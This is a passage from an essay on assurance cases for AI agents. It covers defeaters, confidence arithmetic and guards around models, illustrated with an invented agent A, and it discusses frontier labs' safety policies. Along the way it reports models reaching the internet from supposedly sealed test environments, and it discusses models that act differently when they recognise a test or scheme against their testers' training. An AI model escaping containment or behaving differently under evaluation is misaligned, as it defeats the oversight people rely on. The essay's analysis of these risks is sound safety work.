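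With this shortcut, the 1 in 10,000 is an average over two possibilities, a 90 per cent chance that A never breaks its limit and a 10 per cent chance that it does so as often as 1 task in 1,000. In the second case the bound is false. A company that uses the shortcut therefore has to state its claim as an average that includes its own uncertainty. Rushby says that the simple version is not fully rigorous.

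The probability of getting through *n* tasks without a failure is *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ, which never falls below *q*. Rushby uses this to explain how regulators can certify aircraft for a lifetime of hundreds of millions of flights after only about a thousand test flights. They first need confidence for the early months and a small fleet, and each period without failures then supports a longer one. The company could likewise begin with a claim about A's first two weeks, although any doubt about whether the new work differs from the old would return at each extension.

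### Relying on the parts around the model

Nobody can yet write a proof of this kind about A's own choices. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* notes that an assurance case sets out reasons already present in the system's design, and that AI systems may lack the structure to supply them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from this problem in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* and argue that engineers should instead rest a case on simpler components around the AI model.

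Bloomfield and Rushby argue that classical assurance of a critical system requires a nearly complete understanding of how its critical components behave. Engineers cannot get this for components made by machine learning, and testing alone cannot make up for it, partly because the tests would have to sample real use. The AI component should therefore not be the critical one. Engineers should surround it with several layers of guards, which are less complex systems that stop it from doing harm, and build some of them by conventional methods so that they can assure them to a high standard. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the effort to make the AI itself trustworthy. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they repeat the point and object that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think is needed.

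One of their examples is a geofence, a boundary on a map that a drone must not cross. A guard that enforces it needs the drone's position and the boundary, but no information about why the drone's AI chose a destination.

As with a geofence, a conventional program can enforce the bound on agent A by comparing the address of each write with a list, without judging A's intentions. If such a guard lets through fewer than 1 forbidden write in 10,000, the bound holds even if A attempts one in every task. The guard is also easier to test. Engineers can write a program that sends it 30,000 forbidden writes in a few hours, whereas 30,000 trial tasks would take A a long time and a lot of computing power. If the guard blocks them all, the 3/*n* rule applies, provided that the writes are as varied as the ones A might make. This condition raises the same doubt about representative tests as before, but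 now about a small program whose code engineers can read.

Simple guards fail too. Anthropic's models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments that relied on conventional barriers, where people had left a connection open. A guard outside the model helps only if someone has eliminated the defeaters against the guard, including those about who can switch it off.

Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that many guards need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, and engineers have no conventional program that does this well. For these guards, they suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in any one AI component, such as using several that work differently. They describe their own position as one end of a spectrum.

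This is harder for open-ended work, because an automated guard can only enforce a limit that someone has put into a form a program can check. Suppose the company also wanted to claim that A never writes harmful code inside its own repositories. A list of addresses would not help, because the guard would have to judge whether the code is harmful. The guard would need to be a person or another AI system, and the company would have to address the same doubts about weak tests and shared blind spots for that reviewer.

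## What an open defeater does to the claim

When the company wants to start agent A, some defeaters will probably still be unsettled, and the company needs to know how they affect the claim. Assurance 2.0 has unusually exact rules for this. Bloomfield and colleagues give each claim in a case one of three values. "True" and "false" have their ordinary meanings, and "unsupported" means that the case does not currently settle whether the claim is true.

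### How doubt travels up the argument

Assigning values starts at the bottom of the diagram. A claim with nothing underneath it is unsupported. An assumption counts as true if the writer has marked and justified it, and a claim that only reports a measurement counts as true if the evidence is there. A claim higher up counts as true if every claim directly below it is true, including any side claim, which justifies the step (for example, by stating that a list of parts is complete). Otherwise it is unsupported.

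If a defeater is true or unsupported, the claim it points to becomes unsupported, however much evidence that claim has. If the defeater points to a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning, the claim directly above that evidence or step becomes unsupported instead. Only a false defeater leaves the argument unchanged. Even a newly added doubt with nothing to support it counts as an unsupported defeater, so it blocks the claim.

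An open defeater thus has the same effect on the claim as a sustained one. The company has to investigate an open defeater, whereas for a sustained one it has to repair the argument and perhaps the system.

An "unsupported" verdict can be more serious than it sounds. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the top claim is "the system is safe", the verdict means there is more work to do, but if the claim is "this argument establishes that the system is safe", it amounts to false. A manager deciding whether to start A is asking about the second claim.

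The table applies the rules to a small invented tree for agent A. The open doubt is about new repositories, and the company found it while writing a counter-case.

| Node | What supports it | Value while the doubt is open | Value once the doubt is eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** at most 1 violation in 10,000 tasks | The attempts, barriers and side claims | Unsupported | True |
| **Attempts:** A attempts a forbidden change in at most 1 task in 200 | Log of the trial tasks | True | True |
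| **Barriers:** they let through at most 1 of A's attempts in 50 | Permission tests | Unsupported | True |
| **Side claim:** A makes at most one attempt per task | Log of the trial tasks | True | True |
| **Doubt about the barriers:** a new repository stays open to changes for up to a day | Nothing yet | Unsupported | False |
| **Reply to the doubt:** no repository accepts a write from A until the overnight job has set its permissions | A new rule in the permission system, and test writes to new repositories | Not yet in the case | True |

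While the doubt is open, the barriers claim and the top claim lose their support, even though the permission tests are still there and may be good. The attempts claim keeps its value, so the engineers who produced the trial log have nothing to redo. Once the company has changed the permission system and tested the change, the reply is true and the doubt is false, so the barriers claim and the top claim become true again.

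Bloomfield and colleagues concede that doubt about one part of a case might also affect the parts below it. If somebody challenges the definition of "task" at the top of the case, the evidence below may be about the wrong thing. They found no uncontested rule for handling this and leave people to decide which lower parts need work.

### Why "false" does not travel the same way

Suppose the attempts claim is false because A attempts a forbidden change in 1 task out of 50. The top claim is then unsupported, but not necessarily false. If the barriers let through only 1 attempt in 500, the violation rate is 1 in 25,000, well within the bound. Concluding that the rate is high because A often attempts forbidden changes would deny the antecedent, the fallacy that threatened the electrician's case.

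A claim becomes false only through counter-evidence or an exact defeater. Counter-evidence contradicts the claim it was meant to support. For example, a log that was expected to be clean might show 12 violations in 46,050 trial tasks, when the bound allows about 4.6. An exact defeater negates the claim, so if the defeater is true, the claim is false.

Bloomfield and colleagues use an "or" step to join the possible reasons for a failure. Under their published rule, the parent of such a step is true if any reason is true and unsupported otherwise. Read literally, this is awkward for arguments by elimination, because "the light is faulty" stays unsupported even after the electrician has refuted every reason on the list. If the list is complete, refuting them all does make the claim false, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept the same inference for other steps whose parts are equivalent to the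 whole. Their software does not draw this inference because it does not interpret what the claims mean, so they recommend an exact defeater in such cases. According to their 2024 report, the software did not yet handle false values at all, so a team using that version would have to trace them by hand.

### Doubts about doubts

A reply to a defeater can itself be a defeater, which Bloomfield and colleagues call second-level. In the tree, the reply about the overnight job is an exact second-level defeater, because if no repository accepts a write from A before the job has run, the doubt about new repositories is false.

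Showing that the doubt was poorly supported would not have been enough. The doubt came with an estimate of 1 violation in 4,500 tasks, which assumed that 1 attempt in 10 lands in the open repository. An engineer could correctly object that nobody had measured that 1 in 10. Under the rules, an ordinary second-level defeater like this makes the doubt unsupported, but an unsupported doubt still blocks the barriers claim because it may still be right. This rule guards against a common mistake in meetings, where people treat a criticism as answered once somebody finds a flaw in the critic's reasoning.

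Bloomfield and colleagues also warn against a cascade in which one person writes "A stays within its bound", another writes "it does not", and the first replies "it does". The third statement only repeats the first. A second-level defeater should usually attack a specific claim in the argument that supports the doubt, such as the claim that new repositories wait a whole day for their permissions.

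If the company keeps the refuted doubt in the file as a note, it should add a short account of the original problem, because Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a note can be hard to follow once the system has changed.

### The looser rule in Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one of the two notations in common use. An extension to GSN lets a reviewer attach a "dialectic challenge" to a box, or to the arrow between two boxes, and mark a refuted claim with a large X. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN has no separate value for "unsupported" and leaves experts to judge how far the effects of a challenge spread. The person drawing the diagram also decides whether the finished version shows the challenge.

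The advantage of judgement is that an expert can see when a doubt about a minor branch hardly matters, whereas under the rules of Assurance 2.0 even the smallest doubt can remove support for the top claim. But two experts may reach different verdicts from the same diagram, and an expert under pressure to finish can decide that a doubt's effect stops just below the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer their own system, Assurance 2.0. For a company that both builds the agent and judges the case, the strict rule seems safer, since anyone who wants to ignore a doubt has to do so openly.

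A strict default can work in practice if somebody has to settle the doubt quickly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when monitoring of OpenAI's most capable models flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

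### The demand that no new information would change the verdict

An argument with no open defeaters may still be bad, because perhaps nobody looked hard for them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore also require it to be indefeasible. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this idea from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, and starts from an example of Bertrand Russell's. Alice sees a clock that shows two o'clock and believes it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet most people would not say she *knows* the time.

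The company could be in Alice's position. Suppose its log shows no violations because the logging program crashed on the first day, and A in fact made none. The claim would be true and the company would have a log to support it, but the log would have looked the same if A had damaged fifty repositories.

Many philosophers respond by requiring that no further fact would undermine the justification if the believer learned it. This requirement needs refining, because some facts are misleading. In a standard example, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother says he is away and that his identical twin was in the library, but she has dementia, and there is no twin. Hearing her statement would undermine the witness's belief until the witness learned about her illness. So the requirement becomes that there are no *undefeated* defeaters.

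Rushby departs from the philosophers here because only an omniscient being could check every fact. His working test is that there is no new information, "or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any", that would make people retract their belief in the case. A sound case must meet this test and also have strong enough evidence.

Rushby responds to the objection that a team might spend a great deal of time on defeaters that turn out to be harmless. He believes that a truly indefeasible case makes them quick to dismiss, because the reasons are already on record. He gives the same answer to the worry that reviewers will raise endless nuisance defeaters. This answer works for a case that is nearly complete, but early on, the record is short and the team has to investigate most doubts from scratch.

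The harder objection concerns unknown unknowns, and it is strongest for frontier models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. Aviation engineers can say roughly what kind of news would surprise them, but an informed reviewer of a frontier model can always name credible news that would change the verdict, such as a better harness, a new kind of cooperation between copies of the model, or a sign that the model recognised when it was being tested.

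In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment) alone. Anyone who had based a case on sandboxing in June would have had to withdraw it in July.

Rushby replies that the test is valuable because it is demanding, since it forces people to argue that they have thought of everything. That is a reason to aim for the standard, but it does not show that a case for a frontier model can meet it. The objection is probably right about claims such as "this model will never try to leave its environment". It is weaker against a narrow claim about a simple guard, such as a program that compares addresses with a list, because engineers who have read every line of the program may be unable to imagine much that would change their minds.

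"We cannot imagine any" is also an imperfect test because people with less imagination pass it more easily. A team that has never heard of agents sharing notes will easily conclude that no news about shared notes could matter. The company should ask outsiders to try to imagine such news. Any answers they give are useful even when nobody can rule them out, because the company can list them as events that will reopen the case.

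### Accepting a doubt

Most cases will therefore have some remaining doubts. The company can leave a defeater open and not make the claim, narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt. To accept a defeater, Bloomfield and colleagues require a written justification that the risk is tolerable given its likelihood and impact. Acceptance also needs a named person who is responsible for it. The table shows an example acceptance for agent A, with invented entries, about a gap that remained after the company changed its permission system.

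| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Unless an administrator opens a new repository by hand in an emergency, before the overnight job has set its permissions |
| Likelihood | About 2 emergencies in 90 days, each leaving one repository open for up to a day |
| Impact | An expected 0.02 violations in 1,800 tasks, or 1 in 90,000; the likely damage is an edited file that a backup can restore |
| Reasons | Without emergency access, an urgent repair could wait until the next morning |
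| Decision-maker | The head of the department that runs network N, by name |
| End of the acceptance | Day 90, or the third emergency, whichever comes first |

The likelihood calculation is the same as before. Over two open days, A does 40 tasks and makes about 0.2 forbidden attempts, and 1 attempt in 10 lands in the open repository.

Even a doubt as small as 1 in 90,000 takes the total over the bound, because the limits in the tree, 1 in 200 and 1 in 50, already multiply to exactly 1 in 10,000. To accept the doubt and still meet the bound, the company would have to tighten another limit. If it showed that the barriers let through at most 1 attempt in 60 instead of 1 in 50, the limits would multiply to 1 in 12,000, and adding the doubt would bring the total to about 1 in 10,600. A second doubt of the same size would bring it to about 1 in 9,500, which is over the bound.

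A company can end up asserting a false claim by accepting many small doubts, each signed off by a sensible person, if nobody adds them up. The rules of Assurance 2.0 don't prevent this. A defeater accepted as a residual risk gets the value "false", as if someone had refuted it, and the claims above it go back to "true". An executive who sees only the value of the top claim cannot tell a case with no remaining doubts from one with thirty accepted doubts.

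The page that goes to the executives should therefore show the accepted doubts next to the claim. For A, it might read "true, with one accepted doubt", followed by the name of the person who accepted it and the share of the bound that each part uses: 83 per cent for the tested barriers, 11 per cent for emergencies and 6 per cent to spare. A doubt whose likelihood nobody can credibly estimate, such as "unless A behaves differently when it recognises a trial", needs a separate line. An executive who accepts that doubt should know that the 6 per cent does not cover it. The company would do better to limit the damage with a guard, so that the claim depends less on whether A behaves differently in trials.

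Who asks for a doubt to be accepted also matters. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that no additional security protocols followed. The employees spoke anonymously, though the reporters saw the messages, and better monitoring might not have stopped the attack. If the account is accurate, the executives in effect accepted the doubt to meet a release date, which has no bearing on how likely the doubt is to be true or how much damage would follow.

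The same company later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra rather than accept a doubt that its tests had sustained. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task runs into friction. The model had improved on laziness. A developer who fixes either problem has to test for the other again, because a model that learns to push through obstacles may also push through those it should respect.

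### Reopening the case and setting an end date

A verdict depends on what people knew when they reached it. News from outside adds a doubt to one of the claims in the tree, and that claim is unsupported until somebody has dealt with the doubt. Branches that the news doesn't affect keep their evidence. The table shows this for four kinds of news about agent A.

| News | Claim that loses its support | Work that the company can probably keep |
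|---|---|---|
| A new tool for A | Attempts and barriers | Permission tests for writes that do not go through the tool |
| New weights | Attempts, and the side claim about one attempt per task | Most tests of the barriers, although a more capable agent may find gaps that the old one missed |
| An incident elsewhere, such as agents sharing notes about an unprotected server | Barriers | The trial log, and the permission tests if network N turns out not to have the same gap |
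| Better elicitation, for example a larger token budget that changes what the model does | Attempts | Tests of the barriers |

New weights also void the company's claim about A as worded, so it needs a new claim as well as new trials. The tree shows how much of the old argument the company can reuse. That is the main attraction of incremental assurance, in which a company revises a case as the system changes instead of writing a new one each time. Reuse depends on someone recording which version of the system each piece of evidence came from, since a permission test from last spring looks the same in the file as one from yesterday.

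Some changes are gradual and produce no news, so the claim also needs an end date. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer measures some dangerous capability in its models and finds that they stand at a quarter of the threshold at which the harm becomes possible. The measured quantity doubles every four months as new models come out. A claim that covers the successors as well as the present model lasts until the quantity has doubled twice, which is eight months. In general,

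months left = *T* × log₂(threshold ÷ current level),

where *T* is the doubling time in months.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. If weak elicitation brought out only half of what the models can do, they are already at half the threshold, and four months are left. If the doubling time is three months, six months are left even with perfect tests. The eight months also start at the measurement, so a developer that takes two months to publish its case has only six left. Capabilities jump with new models, and a single release could use up several months of the margin. A careful developer would set the end date well before the calculated one and measure again at every release.

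The claim about agent A covers one fixed version for 90 days, so it does not run out in this way. If the period passes without a violation, the company will want to extend it. Rushby cites a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that helps determine how far. If reviewers have at least 90 per cent confidence that a system has no relevant fault, and it has already run without failure for more than a tenth of its planned total, then its chance of completing the total without failure is well above 90 per cent, even on the worst assumptions about how often a faulty system fails. After 1,800 clean tasks, the company could plan for a total of almost 18,000, but only if the reviewers started with at least 90 per cent confidence that the agent had no relevant fault.

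### What companies and laws require while doubts remain

No developer has to do any of this unless a policy or law requires it. OpenAI's rules have changed several times. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an earlier version, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and the company's leaders decide. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them. OpenAI announced that it had held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that month while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards.

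*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the September guidelines require before such a run starts or continues. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research area, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs.

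The veto resembles an open defeater in Assurance 2.0, because one objection is enough to block the claim. The dissent report is weaker, since the team must answer it but need not refute it. If no leader uses the veto, a run can go ahead with the dissenter still unpersuaded. The leaders would at least have read the dissent, which a finished case does not show to an executive.

The guidelines also have a heading for the completeness of the residual risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi worries about this habit of listing risks one by one, presumably because a list holds only what somebody has thought of. Thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines are also narrower than their title might suggest. They cover reinforcement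 learning but not the deployment of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In its November post, OpenAI filled part of this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

Anthropic took a different position in August, when it said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That conclusion depends on people following the safeguards, so the natural defeater is "Unless someone fails to follow a safeguard". A reader would want to know who checks this, how often, and whether a lapse automatically reopens the conclusion. Anthropic disclosed in July that people had left a connection open during its evaluations, which is a reason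 to take the defeater seriously.

Laws also set a timetable for review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Six months can be too long for a quantity that doubles every four, because it grows by a factor of 2.8 in that time. The invented developer at a quarter of its threshold would be at about 0.7 of it by the next review, but one that started at 0.4 would have crossed it.

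Under audit laws such as Illinois SB 315, outsiders also read the argument. How much an auditor can do about remaining doubts depends on access. An auditor who receives only the finished argument sees no open doubts, because accepted doubts are marked "false" and refuted ones may be hidden. With the dissent reports, the acceptances and the raw logs as well, the auditor can investigate whether each "false" came from evidence or from someone signing off on the doubt. OpenAI commits in its guidelines to giving auditors enough access to verify the case.

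OpenAI's arrangement with four outside assessors, signed on November 16, is a voluntary version of this. thezvi describes it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards. Apollo will publish its limitations and the questions it could not assess, which amounts to publishing its open defeaters. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects what readers can judge. thezvi thinks the arrangement still falls short of the access equal to an employee's that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

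## From remaining doubts to a level of confidence

In Assurance 2.0, the claim about agent A is either supported or unsupported. A manager deciding whether to start A may also want to know how strong the support is, because a claim can stay supported while its evidence weakens. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that a team could accept weaker evidence and still have a sound argument, although people would trust its conclusion less. Engineers have proposed expressing this difference in confidence as a count of eliminated defeaters, a probability, or a word such as "high".

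All of these describe the argument, whereas the 1 in 10,000 in the claim describes A. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and 1 in 20 of their past predictions of sun has been wrong, they can add "and I am 95 per cent confident in the forecast". The 95 per cent comes from the record of the forecasts and does not measure how sunny it will be.

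### Counting the defeaters that are gone

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write confidence as i|n, where n is the number of defeaters at the ends of the argument's branches and i is how many of them the team has eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability. They took the name and notation from Cohen, who, as Graydon shows, meant something different by them.

In Cohen's cumulative series of tests, a grade of 3|5 means that the hypothesis passed the first three of five tests and no more. The grades are only ranks, so the step from 1|5 to 2|5 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 3|5 to 4|5. Except at the two ends of the scale, grades also cannot be compared between hypotheses on different subjects, such as birds and drugs, because the tests differ.

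Cohen considered simply counting the tests a hypothesis had passed, but rejected the idea, partly because some circumstances matter more than others. For a hypothesis about the colour of birds' feathers, whether the birds are mating is probably more relevant than the temperature, so a test that varies the mating season may give more support than one that varies something minor.

David Schum, who wrote on evidence in law and other fields, extended Cohen's grades to chains of reasoning. To get from a witness's testimony to the event, a court must accept that the witness believes the testimony, that the belief matches what their senses recorded, and that their senses were right. Each step has its own list of questions. Suppose the witness does well on 4 of 6 questions about honesty, 3 of 5 about objectivity and 2 of 4 about eyesight. Schum added up the unanswered questions, here 2 + 2 + 2 =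 6, to show how much the court is taking on trust.

Yet Schum also insisted that nobody can do algebra with these grades. Graydon instead treats them as three separate ranks. One witness is at least as credible as another if they rank at least as high on all three, provided that the court asks both the same questions in the same order. If one witness is more honest and the other has better eyesight, we cannot use the grades to rank them.

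Graydon objects that the assurance version drops the conditions that made Cohen's ranking valid. The defeaters have no order, eliminating one does not eliminate the others, and the same scale covers every kind of claim. One of his example defeaters for a software test is that the engineers tested the wrong version. Another is that a random memory error corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it. Each counts as one defeater, although the second is almost absurd.

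The same problem is easy to produce for agent A. Suppose the company has three defeaters against its trials: the trials tested a different agent, the log missed some changes, and A behaves differently when it recognises a trial. The company has eliminated the first two. The table shows what happens when it lists the same doubts differently.

| How the company lists the defeaters | Eliminated | Open | Change in the risk |
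|---|---|---|---|
| As three defeaters | 2 of 3 | 1 | – |
| It splits "a different agent" into weights, tools, memory, scaffolding and permissions | 6 of 7 | 1 | None |
| It adds ten trivial defeaters to the original three and eliminates them | 12 of 13 | 1 | None |
| It splits the open defeater into five cues by which A might recognise a trial | 2 of 7 | 5 | None |

As percentages, the counts range from 29 to 92. A later proposal that Graydon describes turns the counts into a probability curve and rates 8 out of 10 above 4 out of 5, because the team has found and dealt with more doubts. A developer could then raise its score by adding doubts that are easy to dismiss.

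Goodenough and his co-authors anticipated part of this problem. In one of their examples, the same incomplete testing scores 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program or blocks of code. They reply that people should look at the number of doubts still open, which is one in both cases, because it represents the remaining work. They add that an honest developer would not pad the list with trivial defeaters, just as nobody pads a safety case with absurd hazards.

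This is a good answer to the padding in the table, where the number of open defeaters stays at one. It does not help when somebody splits the open defeater, or when two open defeaters differ in importance. Goodenough and his co-authors concede that eliminating either of two defeaters scores 1|2, even if one is more serious than the other. They consider weights inessential, since low-impact defeaters should not be on the list. Graydon replies that two analysts can honestly divide one doubt in different ways. Most defeaters might be similar enough for the count to work, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had checked, and he recommended renaming the measure.

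The head of the project can safely use the count only to follow progress. A higher count this month means more support if the list is unchanged and everything eliminated last month is still eliminated. But the count gives no reason to start A at 15 out of 16 rather than at 12.

### Adding or multiplying the doubts

A probability can reflect the fact that one doubt matters more than another. People estimate how likely each part at the bottom of the argument is to be true, and a rule combines the estimates on the way up. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two rules for a claim that needs all of its parts. If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are the doubts about the parts, the sum of doubts is

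doubt in the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ,

and the product rule is

confidence in the claim = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ).

Barrett and colleagues tried both on their claim that a developer will detect a new AI-assisted cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises its safety case within five more days, and the model is offline a day after that. Each has evidence and a side claim that the evidence applies, and a further side claim covers the step that joins the three, which makes seven numbers in total.

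For illustration, they put the support from the evidence at 60, 90 and 80 per cent. With their values for the side claims, the product rule gives about 20 per cent confidence. The doubts add up to more than 100 per cent, so the sum of doubts guarantees nothing. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from 95 per cent. If all seven parts deserve the same confidence *p*, the two rules require

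7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9929, and *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927.

Either way, each part needs about 99.3 per cent. The results are close because (1 − *d*)ⁿ is almost the same as 1 − *nd* when *d* is small.

A complete case has many more than seven parts. With 100 parts, 95 per cent confidence overall would require about 99.95 per cent in each. Bloomfield and Rushby calculated the result for an argument four levels deep in which every claim rests on four others. With 99 per cent confidence in each of the 256 parts at the bottom, the product is less than 8 per cent. The doubts add up to more than 100 per cent, so their sum guarantees no minimum level of confidence.

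Taken literally, this arithmetic lets a developer raise the confidence figure by deleting parts of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that an argument with a necessary part missing is no longer sound, and that they calculate probabilities only for sound arguments. Dividing a large step into smaller ones can also make each of them easier to believe. Their example is the standard for aircraft software, which requires a layer of detailed requirements between the general requirements and the code of more critical programs. The layer needs its own evidence, but two small steps are more convincing than one large one. When the formula doesn't reflect such an improvement, they let people adjust the result by hand. Barrett and colleagues consider these adjustments ad hoc and hard for others to reproduce.

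Doubts may also have a common cause. The table shows how this affects two parts, each with a doubt of 5 per cent.

| Relation between the two doubts | Doubt if the argument needs both parts | Doubt if either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| True together or not at all | 5% | 5% |
| Never true together | 10% | 0% |

When an argument needs every part to be true, the total doubt is at most the sum of the doubts about its parts, even if those doubts are dependent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption behind both this rule and the product rule, which multiplies the confidence in each part, but Bloomfield and Rushby derive the sum rule without it. The product rule does need independence, unless people judge each part assuming that the others are true. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assessors of a sound case already judge the parts this way.

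A shared cause does much more harm when a company treats either of two lines of evidence as enough. In the table, it raises the doubt twentyfold, from 0.25 to 5 per cent. A's trials and test writes would have this weakness if both relied on the same faulty document.

Someone also has to estimate the numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that estimates vary greatly from one assessor to the next. To seek more repeatable estimates, Barrett and colleagues used language models as a panel of experts. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and estimate again until they roughly agree. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst.

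They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Its estimates were better calibrated than the site's own, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was true. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent. The eighth, for the defeater that a model would scheme to get round the testers' training, was 19 per cent. The standard deviation over ten repetitions was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

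That variation is small for a panel, but 50 copies of one model all lack the same information, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The forecasting questions had known outcomes, whereas we may never find out whether some of these defeaters were true. The estimates are also too coarse, because a part with 99.3 per cent confidence can have only 0.7 percentage points of doubt, much less than the panel's variation from one run to the next. A newer model might forecast better, but its estimates would need to be about ten times as precise to avoid this problem.

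Barrett and colleagues suggest combining human and AI experts. They also caution that their 99.3 per cent applies to one small argument that needs all of its parts. Several different lines of argument for the same claim might do better, as might a claim that includes its own probability, like the claim about A. They leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would call for.

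### Words with a range of values

Users of a method might prefer saying "high" to choosing between 0.92 and 0.93. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) presents a small programming language that lets them do so. The paper lists reasons why few engineers use the numerical methods. Nobody can say why 0.93 would be acceptable and 0.92 would not, and a reader may wrongly take 0.93 confidence to mean a 0.07 chance that the system fails. One method also requires four numbers for every item at the bottom of the argument and at least three for every step.

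In Certus, a word stands for a fuzzy set, which is a set that a value can partly belong to. In one example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 belong fully to "high", and values between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9 belong partly. The user writes rules for combining the words, such as "if confidence in the log is low, confidence in the claim is low". Defeaters also get a word, since a doubt can be more or less credible. Diemert and Weber use 12 rules from their earlier work to determine how defeaters affect a claim.

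Certus also has a ready-made rule for combining several items. It scores each word from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", gives defeaters negative scores, takes the average and rounds down. Suppose a claim has ten pieces of evidence, all "certain", and one defeater that is also "certain". The average is (60 − 6) ÷ 11, or about 4.9, which rounds down to 4, so the claim is rated "high". If the defeater is that the company tested the wrong agent, this is a bad answer, because all ten pieces of evidence are about a different agent. In Assurance 2.0 the same defeater would remove the claim's support.

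A user of Certus can write a stricter rule, and a reviewer can read the rules and object to a lenient one. This is harder with methods whose calculations are hidden in software. Diemert and Weber apply the language to one example from the car industry, which shows how Certus works but not whether people who use it reach better verdicts.

### From doubt to a failure rate

The manager of network N may care less about the argument than about the chance that A does something forbidden on its next task. That chance depends on both the bound and the doubt about it. Let *y* be the bound and *x* the probability that the claim is false. If the claim is true, the chance of a violation is at most *y*. If it is false, the argument no longer sets any limit, so the worst case is a violation on every task. On average, the chance is at most

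(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With a bound *y* of 1 in 10,000 and a doubt of 1 per cent, the result is 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt, so even an argument for a bound of zero would give 1 in 100 with the same doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that regulators want catastrophic failures in passenger aircraft to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours and seem to presume that a faulty system will fail. On that presumption, the case for the system would have to justify 99.9999999 per cent confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible".

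Assuming that a false claim means certain failure is usually too harsh. A violation rate of 1 in 9,000 would make the claim about A false, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. If the company can show that the rate stays below some fallback limit *z* even when the claim is false, the average becomes

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × *z*.

Rushby's formula for combining proof and testing is the case where *y* is zero. The table gives the worst-case chance per task for agent A when *y* is 1 in 10,000.

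| Doubt about the claim | A false claim means certain failure | Fallback limit of 1 in 100 | Fallback limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
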